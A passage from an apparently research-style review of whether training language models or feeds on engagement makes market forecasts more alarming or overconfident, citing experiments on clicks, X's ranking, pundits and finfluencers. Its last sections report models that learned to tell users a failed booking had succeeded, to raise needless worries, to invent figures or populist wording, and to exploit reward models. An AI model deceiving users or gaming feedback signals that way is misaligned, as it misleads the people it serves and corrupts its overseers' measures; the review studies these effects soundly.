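The percentages are for one standard deviation, but the studies measured emotion differently and on different sites, so only the directions are safe to compare. The directions for fear and sadness are reversed between the first column and the other two. Robertson and colleagues suggest one reason is that people click in private but share in front of others, with their reputation and loyalties in mind. Another possibility is that a frightening headline may put some people off, and those who open the article anyway are the ones who want to know how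 bad it is.

If these figures held on a single site, a tool whose headlines and articles both became one standard deviation more fearful would get 0.7% fewer clicks, but the share of readers who finish would rise by 14%. Completed reads would therefore rise by about 13%. Rewarding the tool for completed reads would encourage anxious writing, while rewarding it for clicks would very slightly discourage it.

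Confident language may also raise some measures of engagement while lowering others. Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021), in *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media*, found that brands' posts on Facebook and Twitter got more engagement when they contained words such as "always" and "forever". Berger, Moe and Schweidel expected certainty to have the opposite effect on continued reading, and their results for anxiety fit that expectation. However, a brand's promise that its shoes will last forever differs from an economist's forecast, and readers may be warier of an economist who sounds that certain.

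### Whether people trust certain advisers

Many people assume that tuning a publisher's tool on how much readers trust it would reward false certainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested this assumption in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, using 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as a stock's movement or the result of a game, and made their own forecast. They then rated the advice or, in two of the studies, chose between advisers.

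Participants thought better of confident advisers than of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not think less of advisers for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one event "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, most picked the adviser whose advice included uncertainty. However, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

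This suggests that an honest crash forecast can keep readers' trust. "There is about a one in ten chance of a crash this year" expresses uncertainty about the market but not about the estimate. "I'm not sure, but maybe one in ten" gives the same number but would probably reduce trust in the tool somewhat. On this evidence, tuning a tool for trust would remove the "I'm not sure", which does no harm if the estimate is sound, and would do little to change the 10% figure.

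Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people follow uncertain advice as well as approve of it. Participants chose between an adviser's numerical forecast and their own. Some advisers added a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true figure a stated percentage of the time. In all but one study, people were more likely to use the adviser's forecast when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

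Other experiments found a preference for overconfident advisers. Rude (2023), a talk on expertise and forecasting, compares the two groups of studies. Price and Stone (2004) is one of those in which excessive precision seemed to help. It showed people probability forecasts from two hypothetical stock advisers, one well calibrated and the other giving more extreme probabilities than the outcomes justified. People tended to prefer the extreme one. This is much closer to the choice between 10% and 40% than a test of whether people mind ranges.

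Rude asks whether the results conflict because people see the uncertainty differently. People distinguish between what an expert could know and what is down to chance. A forecast of 10% may look like ignorance to readers who think an expert could know whether a crash is coming, while a forecast of 100% may look like bluffing to readers who think crashes are largely chance. That would help explain the mixed results, but it also means that a tool could gain trust by persuading readers that the market is more predictable than it is.

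Audiences may also get more overconfidence than they want. In *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)* (2022), Van Zant found that people expressed more overconfidence when advising others than when making private judgments, even after the recipients had penalized them for it. They seemed to be trying to look competent. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models, which have no careers to protect, but it makes the abundance of overconfident human commentary poor evidence that readers prefer it.

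### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the probability or severity of a frightening forecast and measured the effect on clicks, reading or shares. Price and Stone varied probabilities but measured which adviser people preferred. The stock-market experiment measured reading, but it varied only the investors' mood and described losses that had already happened.

A publisher could easily test whether alarming predictions attract more clicks by taking one story about the market and randomly showing readers a 10% chance of a crash, a 40% chance, or a flat statement that the crash is coming. A second comparison could keep the probability at 10% and vary the predicted fall between 30% and 60%. Afterwards the publisher could ask readers how likely they now think a crash is, to measure how much the exaggeration affected their beliefs. At a click-through rate of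 1.4%, detecting a 10% relative difference in clicks would take about 110,000 impressions per version, which a large news site could collect in a day. For ethical reasons the publisher would have to tell readers the real estimate at the end, which would make it hard to learn whether those told that the crash was coming would otherwise have returned the next morning.

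## Evidence from social feeds, pundits and financial influencers

Social media platforms constantly run something close to the missing experiment, because their ranking systems pick the posts that people seem likely to engage with. The platforms rarely publish the results, but outsiders can compare what an algorithm shows people with what they would have seen without it. Researchers have also studied which people who make public predictions attract a following. Humans wrote nearly all of this material, so it is better evidence of what an engagement-based system would select from AI commentary than of how a language model would learn to write for such a system.

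### What Twitter put at the top

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds that Twitter, now X, let users choose between, using data from 806 American users in February 2023. An algorithm selected posts for one feed based on predicted engagement, while the other showed the latest posts from accounts the user followed. A browser extension collected the top ten posts from the algorithmic feed while hiding them from the user, and the researchers requested the ten latest posts through Twitter's data interface at the same time. Participants then rated the posts, about twenty each time, in a random order that mixed the feeds. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author was, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

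The posts the algorithm selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.23 and sadder by 0.22. They were also more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier (0.27), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09) after reading them, but also happier (0.12). Among political posts, expressed anger was higher by 0.75 standard deviations, though the share expressing anger rose only from 52% in the chronological feed to 62% in the algorithm's.

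Of these emotions, anxiety is the closest to an alarming prediction. Twitter's ranking amplified it, whereas fear words slightly lowered clicks on Upworthy. One possible reason is that Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes, rather than clicks alone. Anxious language also kept people reading in the study by Berger, Moe and Schweidel. An AI tool that writes about market crashes, if tuned on a similar mix of signals, might learn to write anxious posts even if anxious headlines got slightly fewer clicks.

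An anxious post doesn't have to contain a forecast. The audit counted a post worrying about a sick dog the same as one predicting a crash, and it didn't measure whether any post was accurate. It shows that the algorithm selected for emotion, which is at most half of what would have to happen for engagement to exaggerate forecasts.

The comparison between feeds rules out the common objection that people see angry posts only because they follow angry accounts. It may understate the algorithm's long-run influence. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and writers may learn to produce what it promotes, so the chronological feed probably already reflected some of its effects. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated only the first ten posts in each feed. The pattern was the same when Milli and colleagues had GPT-4,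 rather than the readers, judge the posts.

### What users said they wanted

The participants rated the algorithm's posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest ones, and they rated its political posts 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Time spent is a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from behaviour, and for political posts it conflicted with the preference participants stated. A publisher that measured only reading time could miss similar dissatisfaction with its commentary.

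Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. They gave each post 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Posts in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. The feed was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without that hostility, the feed contained much less of it and didn't show people more posts from their own side.

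These results came from a pool of about twenty posts, roughly half of which the algorithm had already chosen. A platform with thousands of posts might do better. The results suggest that asking readers which forecasts they want would reduce the anxiety in a feed but could also filter out unwelcome news. For example, someone who has just put her savings into shares may sincerely say she wants to see fewer crash forecasts, including accurate ones.

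A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between people's values and the posts they are shown. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the security of society, and compared these with the values the users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings of values matched perfectly, and −1 that they were reversed. The average was 0.30 for posts from accounts that users followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts.

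The algorithm doesn't promote unwelcome values to everyone. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slightly positive match for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted expressed values fairly close to their own, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to object. Twitter's 2023 weights heavily favoured replies, so a post predicting a crash could rise in the feed because economists reply to dispute it.

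That explanation is plausible, but little data supports it. The engagement records contain 961 events from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those events, or about 65, were replies. The study also observed users without changing what they saw. It measured a mismatch of values, which doesn't show whether the promoted posts were angrier or made more extreme predictions.

It also makes the best weight for replies harder to choose. Li and Gao found that replies made up a larger share of the engagement with high-credibility sites than with low-credibility ones. A platform that gave replies less weight might bring its feed closer to users' values but also help its less reliable sources.

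### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed the data from the Twitter audit and counted how many participants would have seen each account. Because the sample leaned left, they matched its 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones of similar age, income and other characteristics. The Associated Press appeared in 52 of these 376 people's chronological feeds but only 12 of their algorithmic ones. The *New York Times* fell from 56 to 23. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October, rose from 94 to 179, and most of the other accounts with large gains belonged to provocateurs or influencers.

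To find out what the winners had in common, Efstratiou and colleagues used a language model to label posts as "agitating" if they stirred up controversy or conflict. One of their examples, "Politician X is trying to destroy America", resembles an alarming prediction. Across 2,667 accounts, those that posted more agitating material gained visibility, while those that posted more political material lost it once the analysis controlled for agitation and other differences. This suggests that the algorithm promoted conflict rather than politics as such. The labels are only moderately reliable. When one of the researchers checked 200 posts, agreement with the model was 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

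Some of the gains may have had little to do with engagement. The strongest predictor of added visibility was whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account, which was associated with reaching an average of 1.5 more of the 376 participants. He also tended to interact with accounts that were more agitating than most. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones overall, but they gained no more than neutral accounts after the researchers accounted for Musk's attention, verification and posting style. Because the platform's owner is so central to the network, outsiders can't easily tell whether the algorithm promoted accounts because users engaged with them or for other reasons.

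Accounts that often linked to other websites also lost visibility, and the researchers suggest that the algorithm was optimized to keep people on Twitter. News organizations often link to their own articles, so this may explain part of their lost visibility. It would also be a problem for a careful commentary tool, because a post that links to the evidence for its 10% estimate might reach fewer people than one that just states a number.

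Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a similar pattern in data from that summer, after the site had become X. They collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in the chronological feed and in the algorithmic one. News outlets supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic feed. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. The average post had 2,781 likes in the chronological feed and 13,212 in the algorithmic feed.

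If a news agency and an activist both write about the risk of a crash, people who use the algorithmic feed are therefore more likely to see the activist's version. Activists are sometimes right about a danger before news agencies are, and none of these studies checked which source's claims turned out to be more accurate.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The switch had no detectable effect on their well-being or on how much they disliked the other party.

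Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people's views. The researchers think this is because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. People had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Similarly, if a publisher stopped optimizing its commentary tool for clicks and readers' expectations of a crash stayed the same, the optimization might still have raised those expectations months earlier.

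In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers working with Meta gave users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed them less from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably affected polarization, which is a good reason to doubt that people believe whatever a feed promotes. The results are less informative about forecasts, because attitudes to political parties are long-held and hard to change. A reader who has never thought about the probability of a crash may be much easier to influence, but the experiments didn't test anything like that.

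*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five feeds meant to be better for people against the platforms' own rankings. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One feed moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added stories from 95 credible news sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

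The results for time spent are more relevant to forecasts. People with the altered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, as expected if the platforms' rankings were good at holding attention. On X, however, they spent 0.32 more minutes a day, so X's own feed held their attention slightly less well than the alternatives did. These differences are small (about 20 seconds a day on X), and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

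The result for X suggests that a platform may not know whether λ, the bonus for alarm, is positive or negative for its own users. It may be promoting conflict because conflict raises replies, which its formula counts heavily, even though users spend no more time on the site. If so, a platform could make its feed calmer without reducing the time users spend there. But calmer feeds did reduce that time on Facebook and, to a lesser extent, on Reddit.

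Users with the better feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop was larger, 0.068, for people who got the additional news, and their knowledge of the news didn't measurably improve. Stray and colleagues aren't sure why people's experiences got worse, but they point out that negative news can be upsetting and that the additional news displaced posts people may have valued. A commentary tool that reported real dangers accurately might get poor ratings for similar reasons.

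None of these experiments changed the supply of posts, but writers can adapt to what gets engagement. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative accomplishments. This is a correlation, and attacks may cluster around events that would get attention anyway. But politicians can see which of their posts do well, and some will presumably write more like them. A developer who retrained a language model every week on its most popular posts would make the same adjustment faster and more thoroughly than a politician would.

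### Confident pundits

Sports pundits make a better test than social feeds, which are full of posts that predict nothing. A game's result shows within a day or so who was right. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, used these quick results to study whether the public rewards accuracy or confidence. They collected over a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used a large table of text patterns to extract 1.6 million predictions. They counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another as confident, but not a prediction that it would "beat" the other. Among accounts whose owners claimed sports expertise, they classed those verified by Twitter as professional and the rest as amateur.

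Smith and Wooten then estimated how accuracy and confidence related to an account's follower count, controlling for its age, how often it tweeted and similar factors. For professionals, predicting every game correctly was associated with about 3.5% more followers, and being confident in every prediction with almost 17% more. For amateurs, the figures were 7% and almost 20%.

The difference is larger in practice, because nobody predicts every game correctly. If the 3.5% gain is spread evenly across the range from 0% to 100% accuracy, a professional who improved from 50% to 60% would gain about 0.35%. Without any more skill, a professional who went from using "destroy" half the time to using it all the time would gain about 8%.

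Smith and Wooten conclude that audiences want confidence, because amateurs show the same pattern as professionals without a television network telling them how to behave. This weakens the idea that broadcasters force confidence on an unwilling public, but it doesn't establish that confidence wins followers. The predictions came from a few weeks in one autumn, while the accounts had gained followers over years, so most followers were already following them before the predictions appeared. Popular pundits may sound confident because they are popular. Or fans may enjoy lively wording, such as "destroy" instead of "beat", rather than confidence itself.

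The measure also combines confidence with the size of the predicted outcome, which ought to be measured separately. "The Tigers will destroy the Yankees" sounds surer than "the Tigers will beat the Yankees", but it also predicts a bigger win. If the Tigers then win by one run, the prediction would presumably count as correct even though it overstated the margin. The equivalent in market commentary would be to count a prediction of a 60% fall as fully correct after a 30% fall.

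The accuracy scores may also be unreliable. Smith and Wooten list six verified accounts as examples, including ESPN and its program *Baseball Tonight*. Together they got about 41 of 131 predictions right (31%), while coin tosses would have got about half right. This may have been bad luck, since many of the predictions must have concerned the same few games. But the text patterns may also have misclassified some tweets, and such errors would make accuracy look less valuable to followers than it is.

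These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Gaertig and Simmons, whose participants were happy to take advice that came with probabilities. Neither "beat" nor "destroy" gives a probability, and baseball fans on Twitter are mostly there to be entertained. Smith and Wooten mention Nate Silver, a statistician who became famous for election forecasts stated as probabilities. In 2012 he gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of re-election. He was sure of that estimate but not that Obama would win, and when a television pundit criticized the forecast, Silver offered him a $1,000 bet for charity.

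### Prominent experts and popular stock tips

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than their more obscure colleagues. He also found that how experts reasoned mattered more than whether they were optimists or pessimists. "Hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea, made more extreme forecasts and were less accurate than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily.

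Tetlock's finding is better evidence than a follower count because he scored probabilities against outcomes, which a test for exaggeration requires. But journalists choose whom to interview, and they may favor experts with one big idea because they can explain a war in thirty seconds, whether or not viewers would prefer experts who draw on many ideas. Frequent television appearances may also make people overconfident. Whatever the cause, the finding concerns overconfidence, which can make a forecast too alarming or too reassuring.

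Falsely reassuring predictions can cost investors as much as false alarms. Smith and Wooten recall that the television host Jim Cramer told viewers in March 2008 that the investment bank Bear Stearns was fine and that they shouldn't move their money. The bank collapsed about a week later.

A single famous blunder is weak evidence, but a large study of financial influencers also found more mistaken optimism than mistaken alarm. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2023) examined stock tips on a social media platform for investors and estimated each influencer's skill. It classed 28% as skilled, with tips that beat comparable investments by 2.6% a month. Another 16% had no skill either way. The remaining 56% gave advice that did worse than comparable investments by 2.3% a month. At that rate, an investor who followed such advice for a year would end up about 24% behind.

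The influencers whose advice lost money had more followers than the skilled ones, and more influence on what ordinary investors bought and sold. So in the setting closest to the crash tool's, popularity was associated with bad forecasts, but the bad advice usually made followers too optimistic rather than too fearful.

Kakhbod and colleagues explain the popularity of influencers who give bad tips by people's tendency to follow others who resemble them. An investor who already likes a rising stock follows someone else who likes it, and neither needs to exaggerate. The bad tips could have come first and the followers later, with no reward for attention involved. To find out whether attention encourages bolder tips, researchers would need to track the same influencers over time and see whether they gain followers after a bold tip, before its outcome is known, and whether their next tips become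 bolder as a result. Without such evidence, the safest inference is that a market commentary model trained to imitate the most-followed accounts would learn from some of the worst forecasters on the platform. It would probably learn to recommend buying more often than to warn of a crash.

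## Experiments that train language models to please an audience

A model that writes its own posts and learns from the response could find new kinds of exaggeration, beyond those it would pick up by imitating popular accounts. Several teams have trained models on audience feedback, often from a simulated audience, in which a language model plays the readers. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model to make forecasts that get engagement and then scores those forecasts against outcomes. The closest experiment counted invented numbers in posts about the news.

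### Training on simulated likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each has about eight billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models wrote sales pitches, political campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. The social media posts are the closest to AI commentary.

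For the posts, El and Zou used 1,024 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* for training and another 1,024 for testing. They told the model to write a post that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. It wrote two posts about each article, with some reasoning before each. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played twenty readers, each with a different short biography. Each reader explained what they thought of the two posts and then chose the one they would like.

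El and Zou tried two ways of learning from these choices. One was to train the model further on the post most readers preferred, together with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other post. This is one round of imitating winning drafts, the process that made the crash forecasts drift in the earlier theoretical example. The other method added a second task, predicting what each reader had said about the two posts. Unlike a bare choice, a reader's reasons can show which part of a post worked.

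Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on the test articles. Qwen won 55.4% of the readers' choices after training on winning posts and 57.5% after also learning the readers' reasons. Llama won 52.8% and 52.4% after the same two kinds of training. El and Zou describe Qwen's 57.5%, which is 7.5 points above an even split, as a 7.5% engagement boost, but a share of head-to-head choices doesn't show how many more likes a post would get.

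To measure disinformation, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, check whether each post contained a number or other quantitative claim that wasn't in the article. Some of the biographies in the original simulated audience belonged to film characters. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The table gives the percentage of posts with invented numbers.

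| Model and simulated readers | Untrained | Trained on winning posts | Also trained on readers' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The best-known result is in the top row, where Qwen's disinformation rate rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. With the same readers, Llama's rate fell from about 80 posts to 68 with one method (down 14.7%) and to 57 with the other (down 28.9%). The rate rose in three of the table's eight comparisons, all with Qwen. Llama became more popular every time, so a model can gain likes without inventing more numbers.

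Some of these differences may be due to chance. The instructions to the untrained models don't mention the readers, so each model's rate should be about the same for both audiences, but Qwen's were 1.66% and 2.70%, and Llama's were 7.78% and 5.86%. Qwen's rise to 4.79% in the top row is probably real, because it is about four times the difference that random sampling of posts would typically produce. But it seems to come from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently.

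El and Zou (ICML 2026) use the name "Moloch's Bargain" for competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour. Their campaign statements fit that description better than their news posts do. Populist language became more common in the statements with both models, both audiences and both training methods. In Qwen's statements for the readers with biographies, it rose from 26.7% to about 30%. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, and the trained versions warned of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. The trained versions' wording is more alarming, though it isn't a forecast. The readers' preferences seem to have pushed the models toward such language more reliably than toward inventing numbers.

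### A death toll of 80

One article in the test reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people and injured 180. The untrained model's post gave no figures. The model trained on winning posts repeated the article's figures. The model also trained on the readers' reasons wrote that the attack had killed 80.

El and Zou count this as disinformation because the article doesn't contain the number 80. The exaggeration is small, less than 3%, and "at least 78" doesn't rule out 80. But the post also dropped "at least", which made the claim sound more certain by turning a provisional minimum into an exact count.

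The check for invented numbers is a poor general measure of exaggeration. It would flag a death toll of 60 as readily as one of 80. If an article gave a 10% chance of a market crash, the check would catch a post that gave 40% but miss one that said "the crash is coming", because that sentence contains no number. El and Zou also compared GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments on 20 of the posts. The two agreed on 18, but 20 posts are too few to show how accurate the rates in the table are.

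The invented numbers can explain only a small part of the extra popularity. Training added them to about 3.1% of Qwen's posts. Even if this raised each of those posts' chance of winning its contest from 50% to 100%, it would account for only 1.6 of the 7.5 points. The rest must have come from something else, probably style. A developer might therefore be able to forbid invented numbers and keep most of the gain.

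Real people judged only the sales pitches. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in 2.6% of the trained model's pitches and 2.3% of the untrained model's, so people can't have preferred the trained model's pitches mainly because of false claims. The participants only stated a preference and did not buy anything.

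### Do simulated readers click like real ones?

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested models against real clicks from the Upworthy archive, leaving out the period with faulty randomization. They trained on headline tests from before October 2014 and evaluated on 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests. The headlines in each pair had the same story and picture, but one had clearly drawn more clicks.

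Jung and An asked the base version of Qwen3-8B, a close relative of one of El and Zou's models, which headline it would click. It chose the headline that had drawn more clicks 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on click records, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model from Anthropic, got 72.1% when asked, slightly less than a simple statistical classifier trained on past results. Training data mattered more than model size, as a model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% after training on clicks.

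These figures overstate how predictable clicks are, because Jung and An chose pairs with a clear winner. The model that scored 86.5% on these pairs picked the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average, 46% of the time.

El and Zou's simulated readers may be no more accurate than the models that Jung and An simply asked. Jung and An didn't test GPT-4o-mini, which El and Zou used, and a majority vote of twenty readers could be more accurate than a single answer. But giving a model personas didn't help much. A mixture of eight personas played by Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on 71.0% of a subset of the pairs. Sonnet also had trouble predicting likes. Given the titles of 200 new short videos and descriptions of some of their frames, it correctly judged whether a video had a high or low rate of likes 58% of the time, compared with 78% for the 8B model trained on real likes.

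The simulated readers also made systematic mistakes. Upworthy headlines with question marks tended to lose to headlines without them, but the 8B model favoured questions when asked what it would click. If that carries over to market commentary, a tool trained on simulated readers might write "Is the crash coming?" where one trained on real clicks would write "The crash is coming". An experiment with simulated readers would then miss a push towards false certainty. A different error could as easily make the experiment show a push that real readers would not create.

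Training on behaviour didn't always produce a better predictor. On a news site where the models were given each reader's earlier clicks, Sonnet did as well as the trained 8B model. For short videos, the trained model picked the one a user had watched for longer only about 56% of the time. A commentary tool trained to score well with such a weak predictor would mostly learn the predictor's errors.

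Jung and An say their kind of click predictor could serve as a reward model for a system that writes headlines, but they call this use "untested". Researchers could use such a reward, along with questions whose outcomes are now known, to compare two copies of a forecasting tool, only one of them rewarded for clicks. Computing power need not be an obstacle, since El and Zou's experiments took about 75 hours in total on a single high-end chip, not counting the paid services that simulated the readers and checked the posts.

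### What happens with real clicks

Companies that own click data have used it to train writing systems. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, traces the use of predicted click rates as a training reward back to 2019. Researchers also trained models to rewrite ads using pairs of ads that came from the same campaign group and differed in click rate by more than 10%.

Meta's advertising model belongs to this tradition. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train it on purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. They trained it only once, on past results, and suggest repeatedly retraining it on the results of its own ads, which could let small distortions build up. They also propose using the method for public awareness campaigns, on vaccination for example, which would bring it much closer to commentary. At present advertisers can reject false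 claims about their own products, but a tool that publishes market news automatically would have no such check.

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Baidu trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write headlines for a feed with more than 100 million daily users. The team trained a reward model on eight million pairs of items with clearly different click rates. Headlines with more predicted clicks received a higher reward, but a second model penalised headlines that were unsafe or didn't match the content. The reward also favoured headlines that differed from the original and from each other.

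To find out what each part did, Chen and colleagues trained versions without it and compared them on 50,000 items. An automatic test measured how well the source supported each headline.

| How the model learned | Predicted-click score | Support from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating popular items | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Reward for clicks, with the faithfulness penalty | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| Reward for clicks, without the penalty | 12.79 | 47.32 |

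Without the penalty, predicted clicks rose by a further 12%, but the support score fell by about 40%. Chen and colleagues describe the result as clickbait and invention. This is stronger evidence than El and Zou's that training for engagement can damage accuracy, because the reward model was trained on real clicks and the damage was much larger. The model trained with the penalty scored higher on both measures than the one that only imitated popular items, and it kept about three-fifths of the increase in predicted clicks.

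However, Chen and colleagues report no live test of the version without the penalty. Its high click score comes from the same reward model that trained it. It may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes, as the version of Meta's AI characters that lost engagement apparently did, so real readers might not have clicked on its headlines. A headline that the source doesn't support may also be too mild, too dramatic or about something else, so the result doesn't show that alarming headlines get more clicks.

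Live tests of the other versions show roughly where the clicks came from. The model that imitated popular items had a click rate 1.5% lower than the original headlines. Adding a program that tried several of the model's headlines on users and favoured those that did well raised the rate to 1.37% above the originals. Training with the click reward raised it to 2.28% above, and a selector that accounted for each user's interests raised it to 2.57%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among drafts, which a publisher can do without training a model on clicks.

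The full system also increased the time users spent reading or watching by 0.87%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the headlines weren't clickbait. But clicks rose by more, so if the figure means total time per user, the average time per click fell by around 2%. The new headlines may have drawn in some people who were less interested in the content.

A developer can also restrain a model while it is writing. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, added two small models that score each possible next word. One raises the chance of words that make the headline interesting, and the other lowers the chance of words that would make it clickbait. They treat the difference as one of degree, where legitimate emphasis becomes clickbait when it overstates the event's importance or certainty.

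That is a useful definition for forecasts, but the evidence for the method is thin. Aperstein and colleagues trained the small models on Reuters headlines and clickbait versions written by GPT-4o-mini, with no click data. They judged the rewriting by a handful of examples and did not test it on readers. Some of the examples are not very restrained. With its clickbait control switched on, the system turned a report that the footballer Harry Kane had broken a personal record into "Can Harry Kane's Unstoppable Form Breed a New Era of Success?" The rewrite adds a hopeful prediction that the original headline did not contain, and because it is a question, no outcome could prove it wrong. Baidu's penalty, which compares the finished headline with the source, seems a better safeguard than a model that recognizes clickbait by its style.

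Even that safeguard would only partly protect the crash tool. It could stop the headline from turning the article's 10% into 40%, but if the article itself said 40% when the evidence supported 10%, a headline repeating that figure would pass.

### Hearts, thumbs and errors nobody sees

Other signals can push a model towards good news. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the model behind Meta's chatbot on the heart reactions that users can attach to its messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined its scores with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

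In a live test, giving hearts a small weight increased them by 9.7%, and tripling that weight increased them by 28%, from roughly 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. Most visibly, the chatbot became more positive and bubbly. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Under strong pressure, it also learned to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

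Nobody measured forecasts here either. Training the crash tool to earn hearts would probably make its published risk drift below 10%, because few people send a heart to a warning about their savings. A developer who replaced clicks with hearts to make the tool less frightening could make it falsely reassuring.

Users can also reward a false statement because they don't yet know it is false. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Similarly, a reader who clicks on a crash forecast can't yet tell whether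 it is false.

Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This question is the closest thing to an alarming prediction in any of these experiments. The model learned to raise worries because they got better ratings than error messages.

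Williams and colleagues simulated these users and designed many of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a model can find such rewards where they exist, but not how often real users offer them. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the bad behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

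A model can respond to engagement without being trained to. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that could see its earlier Twitter posts and revised its posts to make them more engaging. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, although the model hadn't changed. Toxicity is different from exaggeration, but a publisher could set off the same process by pasting last week's most popular forecasts into the instructions for this week's.

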